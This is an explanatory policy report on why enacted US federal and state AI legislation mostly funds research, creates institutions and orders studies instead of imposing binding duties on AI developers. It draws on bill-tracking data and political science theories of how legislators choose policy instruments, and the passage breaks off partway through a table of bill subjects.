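# Why Enacted AI Legislation Favors Capacity Building over Binding Constraints

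## What separates a capacity-building law from a binding constraint?

AI legislation covers every statute that deals with artificial intelligence, from research grants to criminal offenses, and in the United States both Congress and the state legislatures enact it. A capacity-building law adds money, staff, knowledge, institutions or coordination without regulating private conduct. Most of the AI legislation Congress has enacted is of this kind. It funds research, creates offices, orders studies or tells federal agencies how to use AI themselves. A binding constraint is a legal duty or prohibition on those who develop or use AI, enforced by a penalty, liability or an order to stop. A binding constraint meant to reduce harm from AI, such as compulsory testing or incident reporting, is a safety mandate.

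Two federal provisions show the difference between building capacity and imposing a binding constraint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, to provide "support for a network of National AI Research Institutes". The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Once that person sends a valid request, a website must remove the image "not later than 48 hours after receiving such request". A website that ignores the request can face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, while a university that ignores the NSF program only misses a chance at a grant.

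### Two ways of sorting policy instruments

Political scientists use the term policy instrument, or policy tool, for the means by which lawmakers try to change what people do. Two classifications of these instruments help distinguish capacity building from binding constraints.

Lorraine McDonnell and Richard Elmore, who studied how education policy is implemented, proposed four types of policy instrument in 1987. *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* (Capano and Engeli, 2022) distinguishes them by the government resource each uses. Mandates use legal power to set rules. Inducements use money to encourage an activity. Capacity building also uses money, but for "investment in material, intellectual, or human resources". System-changing instruments move authority from one body to another.

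*Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* (Schneider and Ingram, 1990) gives five possible reasons why people are not already doing what a policy needs, and matches a type of tool to each. If people think the law does not direct or permit them to act, authority tools make clear that it does. If they have no reason to act, incentives give them one. If they lack information, skill or money, capacity tools provide it. If they disagree with the aim, symbolic and hortatory tools appeal to their values. If nobody yet understands the problem, learning tools, such as hearings, advisory boards and formal evaluations, help officials find out what would work.

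Neither scheme separates capacity building from binding constraints in quite the way an analysis of AI law needs. Schneider and Ingram class both fines and grants as incentives, because both work through tangible payoffs. Under their scheme, the 48-hour rule is therefore two tools, an instruction (authority) and a penalty for ignoring it (incentive). McDonnell and Elmore would call the whole rule a mandate, but their mandates also include rules that constrain only government agencies. The two schemes also define "capacity building" differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The guide is a capacity tool for Schneider and Ingram, who include information and training, but it falls outside McDonnell and Elmore's definition, which covers only transfers of money. Capano and Engeli rate both schemes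 low on reliability, meaning that two researchers could easily classify the same provision differently.

Schneider and Ingram suggested that lawmakers may prefer capacity building and positive inducements for groups that are important to them, and penalties and force for groups that are unimportant or that the public dislikes. They also cited an argument by the Canadian political scientists Doern and Wilson that policy begins with mild instruments and moves toward coercive ones. Schneider and Ingram suspected that new fields, where information is scarce, rely on learning tools. If political standing drives the choice of instrument, AI companies could enjoy mild laws for as long as they keep their standing, but if the age of the field drives it, the laws should become more coercive as the field matures.

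### Four questions for any provision

A simpler test, which avoids most of the difficulty of classifying laws, is to ask whether a provision binds an agency or a private party, what it requires them to do, by when, and what happens if they don't comply. The test works best on single provisions because one statute often contains several kinds.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It imposes a binding constraint by requiring developers to report serious incidents, and it builds capacity by setting up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

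| Provision | Whom it binds | Required act | Deadline | Consequence of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, image removal | Websites and apps that host users' content | Remove the image and known identical copies | 48 hours after a valid request | FTC enforcement and penalties | U.S. Congress |
| SB 53, incident reports | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | California Legislature |
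| Advancing American AI Act, inventory | Heads of federal agencies, except the Defense Department | List current and planned uses of AI | Continuing | Oversight, no fine | Congressional Research Service |
| National AI Initiative Act, institutes | NSF | Support a network of research institutes | Continuing, as funds allow | Oversight, no fine | Congressional Research Service |
| SB 53, CalCompute | A state agency and a temporary consortium | Deliver a plan for the cluster | January 1, 2027 | None stated; no duty at all until the state provides money | California Legislature |

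The inventory of agencies' AI uses is hard to classify. It is compulsory and has a definite product, and agencies have complied, reporting more than 1,990 uses by January 2025. It doesn't require developers to do anything, although a count of laws containing the word "shall" would include it as binding. Similarly, a requirement that the Defense Department test the AI systems it buys could change a good deal inside the department but would not affect a company with no defense business.

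Binding an agency also works differently from binding a company. Schneider and Ingram observed that authority tools operate mainly inside the hierarchy of government, where subordinates usually do as they are told, and that lawmakers almost always add some other motive when they aim such tools at outsiders. An agency that is slow to comply may face hearings, a critical audit, a smaller budget or occasionally a court order, but not ordinarily a fine. The executive also has wide discretion in how it carries out the instruction, whereas a website cannot change its 48-hour deadline. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to send agencies a memorandum on AI policy, including ways to limit discriminatory effects. OMB issued one in March 2024, which also responded to a later statute and an executive order. In April 2025,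 under a new president, OMB rescinded and replaced that memorandum, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

Some duties on agencies reach companies indirectly. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022, also required OMB to develop a means of ensuring that federal contracts for AI address privacy, civil rights and the protection of government data. A company has to accept these terms to get the contract, but it can choose to sell to other customers instead. Schneider and Ingram class contracts as inducements, which seems right here, although a firm that depends on government sales may see little difference between an inducement and a requirement. A law can also give an agency the power to write rules for private companies. Such a law binds no company when it passes, but unlike an order to write a report, it allows the agency to impose binding rules later. Of the federal AI laws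 enacted up to May 2025, the Congressional Research Service found none that created broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI.

Binding laws also differ from one another on the second and fourth questions. SB 53 requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause names only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. A smaller firm that trained such a model would have to report incidents but would not face the fine for failing to do so. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face the same penalty. Each company writes its own framework, and the act sets no minimum for how demanding it must be. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain large models to test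 them before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a binding AI law, but it is limited in a different way because it does not regulate how AI systems are built. It places duties on platforms and criminal penalties on people who knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The company whose model generated the image has no duty under the act.

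### Capacity and symbolism

"Capacity-building" describes what a law contains. A law is symbolic if its main effect, once in force, is to show concern or take a position, with little change in anyone's conduct or resources. Some capacity-building laws are symbolic in this sense, but not all. Schneider and Ingram separated the two on similar grounds. In their account, capacity tools put facts or resources into a situation, while symbolic tools change only how people see it. They added that even a single statement in a law can score high on more than one dimension.

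A funded center for evaluating AI models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds to what the government can do without giving any company a new duty. With staff and computers, it can learn things about a model that the government would otherwise have to take on the developer's word. A report that comes with no money or staff may inform a later law, or it may go unused. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the 2020 act, produced more than 30 reports between 2022 and 2024, but whether it added capacity depends on what agencies and legislators did with its advice.

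CalCompute is a borderline case. The California Legislature described a fully state-owned cloud platform with expert staff, but the whole section takes effect only if a budget act or other measure funds it. Even then, the section produces only a plan. The consortium's 14 members serve without pay, and the consortium dissolves once it submits its report.

Capacity-building laws are often vulnerable to funding gaps because Congress usually creates a program in one act and funds it through separate annual appropriations. A program can therefore exist in law but lack the money to do its work. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave federal science agencies a long list of AI research tasks, and NSF and other agencies began making grants under it. In 2025 the president proposed cutting NSF's budget by $4.70 billion, from $9.06 billion. Congress does not have to follow such a proposal, but the institutes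 and grants depend on a new funding decision every year. A legal duty on a company, by contrast, stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, though it can have little effect if nobody has the staff or the will to enforce it.

### How a federal bill becomes law

Capacity-building laws and binding constraints go through the same procedure, which gives opponents many chances to stop a bill. After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, it goes to a committee that handles the subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and send the bill to the full chamber, or it can ignore the bill, which is how most bills end. The House passes bills by simple majority. The Senate does too, but ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that a majority supports. The Senate can skip these steps and pass a bill by unanimous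 consent, without a recorded vote, but a single senator can object and stop it, so this route suits uncontroversial bills.

Both chambers must approve identical text, which the president then signs or vetoes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Bills not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress die. The TAKE IT DOWN Act moved through this process quickly. The House Energy and Commerce Committee reported a companion bill, the Senate passed its own version on February 13, 2025, the House passed the Senate version on April 28, and the president signed it on May 19. The criminal provisions applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare before their duties took effect on May 19, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

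Members of Congress attach many AI provisions to must-pass bills, which Congress expects to enact every year or by a deadline. The most important for AI is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. The National AI Initiative Act was part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, and the Advancing American AI Act was part of the one for fiscal year 2023. The AI in Government Act was part of a large spending bill. President Trump vetoed the 2021 NDAA for reasons unrelated to AI, and both chambers overrode him, so its AI provisions became law without needing two-thirds support of their own.

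States have their own legislatures and vetoes, and most have nothing like the Senate's 60-vote rule. But federal law can still preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the act itself preempts local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Preemption is hard to classify using the four questions, because a federal statute that cancelled state AI laws without replacing them would bind state governments, add no capacity, and leave developers with fewer duties.

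## How lopsided is the record of enacted AI laws?

Two measures show how far legislatures favor capacity building. One is the share of enacted AI provisions that bind private companies, and the other is how often each type of bill becomes law. The first can mislead without the second. If legislators introduced ten bills ordering studies for every safety mandate and passed both at the same rate, the studies would outnumber the mandates ten to one even though nobody had blocked a mandate. Researchers have measured the first in some detail for Congress, but their totals for failed bills do not separate one type from another. For the states, there are rough figures for both measures.

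### What Congress has enacted

The most detailed count of federal AI legislation is in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, a two-part study published in July 2025 by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University. The study uses AGORA, the group's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards, and covers 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. A document can be a whole law or one AI-related section of a longer law. National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs) supplied 111 of the documents, and 19 other laws supplied the remaining 36.

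*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators code the archive's documents. One annotator reads the whole document and decides which of 77 codes apply anywhere in it, and a second reviews the result. The codes cover the risks a document governs, the harms it addresses, its governance strategies, its incentives for compliance, and the areas in which people use the AI. To test reliability, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on the least reliable code.

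The five most common strategies in the 147 documents were government studies, government support such as grants and scholarships, evaluations, convening officials and outside experts, and governance development (ordering further documents such as risk frameworks). Performance requirements, pilots and new institutions were rare. The Emerging Technology Observatory concluded that Congress was mainly laying the groundwork to use AI and seldom placed concrete demands on AI systems or their developers. A document can carry several codes (the median in the archive in May 2024 was eight), so the same document can count toward more than one strategy in this ranking.

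Capacity building includes both common and rare strategies. Pilots and new institutions are rare, and they cost more than the common strategies, but they also build capacity. One of the study's examples of a new institution is the AI Security Center that Congress created inside the National Security Agency. Of the three rare strategies, only performance requirements could bind a private company.

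The "evaluations" code is also easy to misread as compulsory safety testing. Both of the study's examples bind agencies. A section of the fiscal year 2024 NDAA directed the Defense Department to streamline how it sets requirements and to find a quick way to check whether commercial products meet its needs. A section of the 2021 act directed the Coast Guard to assess unmanned vessels and report to Congress every two years. The same AGORA code would also cover a law that required companies to test their models before release.

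The codes that the study left out provide better evidence on binding constraints. AGORA's incentives for compliance include fines as well as subsidies, and the Emerging Technology Observatory omitted the whole group because the documents rarely addressed it. A binding constraint needs a sanction behind it, so few of the 147 documents are likely to impose one, though a few more might count because a section can rely on a penalty elsewhere in the law.

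The sample's obvious weakness is its reliance on defense law, which accounts for 76% of the documents. Defense acts mostly instruct the Defense Department, so the absence of rules on hiring software, for example, from 111 defense provisions reveals little about what Congress thinks of such rules. The laws outside defense are better evidence, and they show the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 enacted AI bills between 2017 and May 2025, nearly half of them provisions in defense or appropriations laws. It found no prohibition on AI use in any of these bills.

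A second weakness is that the study counts a single section of a law the same as a complete act. For example, a section that lets the Pentagon make grants for teaching AI and other subjects to high school cadets counts as one document. The five NDAAs enacted during the study's window supply 76% of the documents but are only 21% of the laws (5 of 24). The window also closed two months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the clearest federal constraint on private conduct, became law. That act would have been one of 148 documents, or one of 25 laws. Neither count measures how much a provision matters, and a single licensing law could have more effect than a hundred reports.

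Congress has since enacted more AI legislation of much the same kind. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observed that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had happened in the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 bill, enacted in December 2025. Many speed up military adoption of AI, while others require the Defense Department to write standards for its own use. One creates a steering committee of senior officials to study where AI is heading and what risks it poses, with a report due to Congress by January 31, 2027.

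At least one section of that act does bind private parties. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4*, the act amends the Defense Production Act to prohibit certain investments in emerging technologies. The prohibition applies to investors and does not regulate how anyone builds or uses an AI system.

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm keeps for its clients, listed only one enacted law on August 3, 2026: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which governs private conduct. The tracker covers selected topics and omits the AI sections of the defense acts, so it is a better guide to standalone laws about companies than to everything Congress has passed.

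### The missing federal denominator

The AGORA study contains no failed bills, so it cannot show whether capacity-building bills pass more often than others. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) also counts bills that did not become law, but does not divide them by type. Official records for six Congresses, starting with the one that met in 2015, included 558 bills with AI titles among 82,967 bills of all kinds. Fourteen of the 558 (2.5%) became law. Most bills on any subject fail, so this rate alone does not show that Congress is unusually reluctant to legislate on AI.

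Counting AI laws by title misses AI sections inside larger laws. It also treats a bill as a failure even if Congress moved its text into a defense act. The VCU Wilder School cites a Brennan Center for Justice tally of more than 150 AI bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024, none of which passed. In the same two years, Congress enacted two National Defense Authorization Acts with AI sections. Most of those sections build capacity, so counting by title probably understates the success of capacity-building proposals more than that of binding ones.

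AGORA has since added many bills that never passed. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 684 of its federal documents with activity between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The paper pools enacted and proposed documents because it measures which sectors and risks they cover, and in how much detail. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described governance measures in any depth. Vague text is therefore common in a collection that includes bills as well as laws. The passage process may not be the only reason laws lack specific requirements, because some bills never contained them.

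AGORA also marks whether a document has become law and whether it applies mainly to government or to the private sector. A researcher could use these labels to calculate the missing federal rates by dividing the number of enacted documents of each kind by the total number of that kind. The result would depend on how the researcher treated bills that Congress absorbed into larger ones.

### Passage rates in the states

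State legislatures pass more AI bills than Congress, which makes comparison easier. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) uses a tracker kept by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and sorts 385 state bills into three themes: protection of the individual, transparency and trust, and responsible governance. Their follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), covers 386 bills and gives each bill's status on October 20, 2025.

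Responsible governance was the smallest of the three groups, with 114 bills. Of these, 44 (38.6%) had passed, 64 were still active, and 6 had failed. In the largest group, transparency, 15.5% of bills had passed and 80% were still active. Protection of the individual had the lowest passage rate and the highest share of bills still active.

These figures are enough to work out approximate counts for the other two groups, if each bill belongs to only one:

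1. Taking the 114 governance bills from 386 leaves 272.
2. Transparency is the largest group and governance the smallest, so transparency must have between 137 and 157 bills.
3. Within that range, only a group of 155 gives both 15.5% passed (24 bills) and exactly 80% active (124 bills).
4. That leaves 117 bills on protection of the individual. Their rate is below 15.5%, so at most 18 of them passed.

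A governance bill was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to have passed as a transparency bill (38.6 divided by 15.5), and at least 2.5 times as likely as a bill to protect individuals. Denford and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the governance bills were "standard institution-building proposals with low ideological resistance".

The ratio counts every active bill as not passed. Among bills with a final result, 44 of 50 governance bills passed (88%), compared with 24 of about 31 transparency bills (77%). Most of the gap thus comes from stalled bills, and few bills of either kind were rejected outright. Stalled bills, like defeated ones, leave the law unchanged, but some states carry bills over into the next year, so part of the gap could close later.

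It is also unclear which bills the sample covers. Denford and colleagues describe it in one place as all AI bills from January 2023 through October 2025, and in another as the bills of the 2025 session. The first description cannot be right if other counts are roughly correct, because the VCU Wilder School found 470 state AI bills in 2024 alone. The second is more plausible, but it would mean that the tracker defines AI bills narrowly.

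The VCU Wilder School's own figures allow a second comparison with different data. The school combined annual lists from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which record each bill's status at the end of its session, so stalled bills are less of a problem. The lists contain 888 bills from 2019 to 2024, of which legislatures approved 142 (127 enacted laws and 15 adopted measures). Dividing approvals by introductions gives the following rates.

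| Subject | Introduced | Approved | Passage rate | Compared with private-sector use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies, task forces and oversight bodies | 169 | 36 | 21.3% | 2.4 times |
| Government use | 296 | 52 | 17.6% | 2.0 times |
| Responsible use, mainly bans on discriminatory AI | 138 | 16 | 11.6% | 1.3 times |
| Private-sector use | 264 | 23 | 8.7% | 1.0 |
| All AI bills | 888 | 142 | 16.0% | 1.8 times |

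The gap between studies and private-sector bills is close to the one in the Brookings data. This is somewhat reassuring because the two groups of researchers sorted different sets of bills in different ways. But about half of the bills fall under more than one subject, so a large act that both creates a task force and regulates companies raises both rates. The private-sector category also includes regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules and are hardly binding constraints.

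Differences between states may account for part of the gap. New York's legislators introduced 128 of the 888 bills and approved only 3. If New York's bills are more often binding than those elsewhere, its low success rate would lower the national rate for binding bills. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, suggests this may be the case. New York had 24% of the bills on transparency and labeling but 13% of those on public-sector governance. A proper test would compare how often each type of bill passes within each state.

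The governance and government-use categories also mix different kinds of law. Some help agencies adopt AI, some create committees, and some forbid agencies to do certain things. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, point out that Texas and Montana banned some government uses of AI in terms that resemble the prohibited practices in the European Union's AI Act. Such bans constrain the government without adding capacity. The 38.6% is therefore best read as the passage rate for bills mostly about government, and only loosely as a rate for capacity building.

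### How many laws reach private companies?

In *From Proposal to Passage*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data policy, counts 27 laws enacted in 14 states between 2023 and 2025 that directly or indirectly affect private developers and users of AI. These include rules on frontier models, chatbots and automated decisions. It also counts one federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Legislatures therefore do pass binding AI laws, but these are a minority of the state record.

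Not all of the 27 are binding constraints. The organization's report on the 2025 sessions, by Gluck and colleagues, includes measures that protect companies as well as measures that restrict them. Utah gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a legal defense if they maintain a governance policy. Montana's "right to compute" law limits the state's power to restrict AI, although it also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure.

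The count also leaves out some binding laws. For 2025, Gluck and colleagues excluded changes to criminal codes and most legislation on elections, housing and education, because these seldom create compliance work for AI companies. A state law that makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake, for example, is a binding constraint on AI users but would not be counted. Gluck and colleagues also excluded bills that only create task forces or support workforce training, so the Future of Privacy Forum's totals cannot be used to compare capacity-building laws with binding ones.

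Some of the 2025 results don't fit the general pattern. Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills in 42 states and reported that around 9% became law. Among bills with obligations for industry, however, they reported that 15% of those aimed at particular uses became law, along with 24% of those aimed at particular technologies and 26% of those on liability. The last two rates are higher than the 16% that the VCU Wilder School found for all AI bills in earlier years.

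These percentages are hard to reconcile. Gluck and colleagues state that most of the enacted bills concerned government use or state investment, but they also describe twenty enacted laws with direct obligations for industry, which alone make up more than 9% of 210. Some laws appear under more than one heading, and nine of the twenty still needed a governor's decision when the report came out. The figures are good evidence that narrow, technology-specific bills did relatively well in 2025, but they do not support an exact rate.

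Passage rates also don't measure how much lawmakers cut from a bill before it passed. Connecticut's SB 2 originally imposed a broad set of duties for high-risk AI. The state senate passed it only after reducing it mostly to transparency requirements, and it still did not become law. Gluck and colleagues found that sponsors of many other prominent bills removed or narrowed governance requirements to win votes. When a weakened bill passes, a tracker still counts it as a success for regulation. If binding bills lose more of their content before passage than bills that create a study, the true gap may be wider than the passage rates suggest.

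### Why the trackers disagree

Four counts of state AI bills from 2025 give very different totals.

| Count | What qualifies | Date | Introduced | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, cited by the Congressional Research Service | Any bill that includes the term AI | Late April | More than 1,000 | – |
| Brookings | AI measures in its tracker | June 27 | 260 | 22 |
| Denford and colleagues | AI bills in the same tracker | October 20 | 386 | 68 to 86, by the working above |
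| Gluck and colleagues | Bills that could affect private development or use of AI | October | 210 | 20, including 9 awaiting a governor |

The definition of an AI bill explains most of the spread. NCSL's list runs from chatbot rules to commemorative resolutions that mention AI, while Gluck and colleagues counted only bills a company's lawyers would need to read. The date also matters a lot. Brookings' rate was 8.5% in June, and the same tracker gives about 18% to 22% in October, after California and other states had finished their work, so it is unsafe to compare rates from different months. The 2026 sessions will have the same problem. By March 20, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) already cited an NCSL count of more than 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., most of them too new to have an outcome.

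Trackers also group bills differently, which can reverse a finding. *How different states are approaching AI*, the first paper in the Brookings series, used the June count. Denford and colleagues recall that bills against nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material were then the most numerous, and that none had become law. The University of Florida's Public Utility Center, which published in January 2026 and grouped deepfakes with biometrics, lists 18 such laws in 14 states out of 64 bills, a passage rate of at least 28%. For child safety, it lists at least 17 laws from 72 bills, or 24%.

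The same source lists at least 10 laws from 113 bills on consumer protection, about 9%. For public-sector governance, it lists only the five leading states, which together passed 25 of 223 bills, so the full rate is above 11% by an unknown amount. The low rate for binding bills therefore seems to come mainly from bills that impose broad duties on companies. Narrow rules about deepfakes and children passed at about the same rate as the study bills in the VCU Wilder School's data.

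Both sets of state data show a gap of roughly two to two and a half times for broader private-sector rules, which changes the make-up of what becomes law. In the VCU Wilder School's figures, bills on private-sector use were 30% of those introduced between 2019 and 2024 but only 16% of those approved, while studies and task forces were 19% of bills introduced and 25% of those approved. By this measure, the states' preference for capacity building is moderate, and part of it could still come from differences between states. Enacted federal laws are far more one-sided, with only one standalone law that clearly binds private parties, but without passage rates by type of bill, nobody can tell how much of that imbalance arose after the bills were introduced.

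## Why do legislators gain from laws that ask little of private companies?

Part of the federal imbalance exists before any vote, because members of Congress introduce so many bills that call for studies. Of 240 federal AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, about half concerned task forces, which study a subject and report back. A member who sponsors such a bill can tell voters that Congress is acting on AI, and hardly anyone has a reason to object. Political scientists developed most of this explanation decades ago by studying cases such as tariffs, dams and utility regulation. It explains some capacity-building laws much better than others.

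### Taking positions and claiming credit

David Mayhew's *Congress* (1974) starts from every member's need to win reelection. Mayhew thought this need led to certain activities, two of which bear on AI bills. In position taking, a member publicly states a view that voters or organized groups will like. In credit claiming, a member persuades them that he or she personally made the government do something they wanted.

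Members of Congress benefit from taking a position when they state it, whether or not anything comes of it. Mayhew wrote, "The congressman as position taker is a speaker rather than a doer." He counted introducing and cosponsoring bills as mostly position taking. In early 1973, 76 senators signed on to a measure to block trade concessions to the Soviet Union until it let Jews emigrate without high exit fees. One senator explained that signing offended nobody, while refusing might offend some Jewish voters at home.

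Legislators can also win support from people who want strict AI rules by sponsoring bills that would impose them, even if the bills don't pass. In July 2026, Senator Ed Markey released an "AI Accountability Agenda" that bundled ten of his existing bills, on subjects from algorithmic bias to data centers, according to The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots*. The article also described several new AI bills from that month, including one for monthly safety assessments of chatbots, and predicted that almost none of them would become law. Such position taking helps explain why Congress receives many strict AI bills, but it gives sponsors little reason to do the harder work of passing them.

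Credit claiming works only if something happens and voters believe the member of Congress caused it. Congress has 535 members, so few voters would believe one who claimed to have curbed inflation, but they will believe one who claims to have brought a dam to the district. Mayhew used the term "particularized benefits" for benefits that go to a specific person, group or district, on a scale small enough for one member to get the credit, and that the member appears to have helped allocate. An AI research institute at a local university comes close to this description, but a national rule on testing AI models does not, because its benefit is that a harm doesn't happen, and no voter can tell which member prevented it.

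Mayhew allowed an exception for committee work. A member can credibly claim credit for adding an amendment or blocking a bill in committee, because the interest groups that follow the committee know who did what. Members can therefore earn credit by writing a safety mandate for groups that want one or by quietly stopping it for companies that don't.

Mayhew also observed that members waffle when their constituents are divided or unsure. He wrote that in the late 1960s any competent politician could produce an inoffensive statement on Vietnam. A bill to study AI similarly shows concern to voters who fear the technology without alarming voters who work in it.

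### Benefits without visible losers

Mayhew's argument is about individual members, while Theodore Lowi classified the policies they make. He set out his widely used classification in a 1964 review essay, *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory*. Hall and Nelson quote its main definitions in *Institutional Structure and Time Horizon in a Simple Model*. Distributive policies can be split into small units, each decided more or less on its own, so that winners and losers "need never come into direct confrontation". A regulatory policy applies a general rule, which involves "a direct choice as to who will be indulged and who deprived". Lowi's third type, redistributive policy, moves resources between groups as broad as social classes and has little bearing on most AI bills.

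Lowi argues that the type of policy shapes the politics around it. The cost of one research grant is spread so thinly over taxpayers that none of them has a reason to organize against it. Legislators can therefore support each other's grants, a practice known as logrolling, and settle most of the details in committee. A rule that requires developers to test their models puts the cost on specific companies, which then have a reason to fight it. If Lowi is right, AI grants should pass quietly, and AI mandates should pass only after open conflict, if at all.

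Lowi's categories are hard to apply, however. *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* describes the scheme as attractive but says its author "could never really decide where to draw the lines". AI laws raise the same problem. A task force hands out almost nothing, so it is barely distributive, and it regulates nobody. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is plainly regulatory, but it passed within months with support from both parties. Lowi's contrast explains the research funding better than it explains the studies.

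Distributive bills often win almost everyone's vote. Earlier theory had predicted coalitions of just over half, because a bare majority could keep all the benefits and make everybody share the cost. Barry Weingast's *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms* (1979) explained why legislators would prefer a rule that includes everyone. In the model, as a 2016 summary describes it, there are *N* districts, where *N* is odd, and each has one project. A project is worth *b* to its district and costs *c*, which is less than *b*, and all the districts split the cost of every project that passes.

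1. If a bare majority rules, (*N* + 1)/2 projects pass. Every possible majority is equally likely, so each member's chance of being in it is *a* = (*N* + 1)/2*N*.
2. Each district pays *ac* in either case. A member inside the majority gains *b* − *ac*, and a member outside it loses *ac*.
3. The expected gain is *a*(*b* − *ac*) − (1 − *a*)*ac*, which simplifies to *a*(*b* − *c*).
4. If everyone's project passes, each district gains *b* − *c* for certain. Since *a* is less than 1, this is the larger amount.

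Suppose there are five districts that split all costs equally, and each project costs $6 million and is worth $10 million to its district. If a bare majority of three funds only its own projects, a member has a three in five chance of gaining $6.4 million and a two in five chance of losing $3.6 million, for an expected gain of $2.4 million. Including everyone guarantees each district $4 million. If the projects cost more than they return, however, including everyone makes the expected loss larger.

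In May 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven more National AI Research Institutes, which brought the total to 25, with partner organizations in nearly every state. Weingast's model would predict such a spread. But NSF picks the institutes by competition, so a member of Congress has less influence over the choice than over where a dam is built, and the spread could also come from how widely American research universities are scattered. A sponsor who needs more votes for a research program can enlarge it to reach more districts, while the sponsor of a testing requirement has no funding to spread around and usually has to weaken the requirement instead.

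### What majorities drop to pass a law

James Curry and Frances Lee found that majority parties in Congress seldom force mandates through on their own, even though parties are more cohesive now than when Mayhew, Lowi and Weingast wrote. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), they examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016. Because most laws are minor, they also looked separately at landmark laws, and they tracked the majority parties' declared priorities from 1985 to 2016. Of 254 such priorities, only 10, or 4%, were clear successes without minority support, according to the University of Maryland's *Majority Party Rules*.

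Curry and Lee's 2020 book, *The Limits of Party*, extended the list of priorities to 265 and the period to 2018. They reported in the Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government* that priorities failed outright only a little less often when one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency (43%) than when control was divided (49%). Of the landmark laws enacted since 2010, 90% had the support of most minority-party members in at least one chamber. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* reports that more than 80% of all laws enacted since 2012 won a majority of both parties.

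Majorities win this support by limiting what their bills do. Introducing an interview with Lee in *2021 will feature closely divided Congress and a new president*, Matt Grossmann summarized the finding that when majority parties succeed, they have almost always backed down on the most controversial elements or pursued uncontroversial items to begin with. In a bill that combines a study, some grants and a duty on developers, the duty usually draws the organized opposition. Dropping it is the easiest way to win over the other side, and doing so leaves a capacity-building law.

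Curry and Lee's figures don't measure how often this happens to AI bills, because they cover all subjects and end before most AI legislation. They may also reflect selection by party leaders. If leaders allow votes only on bills with broad support, enacted laws will look bipartisan even if a narrower majority would have passed something stricter. Consensus does not always produce mild laws, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act shows, but a safety mandate usually needs votes from both parties, or at least has to avoid turning one of them against it.

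### Half of federal AI bills concern task forces

Task forces are a good test of these arguments because they bring almost no money to anyone's district. Legislators who wanted only particularized benefits would have little interest in task forces. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, found that legislators have considerable interest in them. The researchers collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced in Congress and the states between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Software sorted the bills into topics by finding words that tend to occur together, and the researchers combined those topics into seven subjects, with some bills belonging to several.

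The table lists the four largest subjects. Percentages are shares of all 1,564 state bills or all 240 federal bills in the sample.

| Subject | State bills | Share of state bills | Federal bills | Share of federal bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 32% | 45 | 19% |
| AI task forces | 409 | 26% | 122 | 51% |
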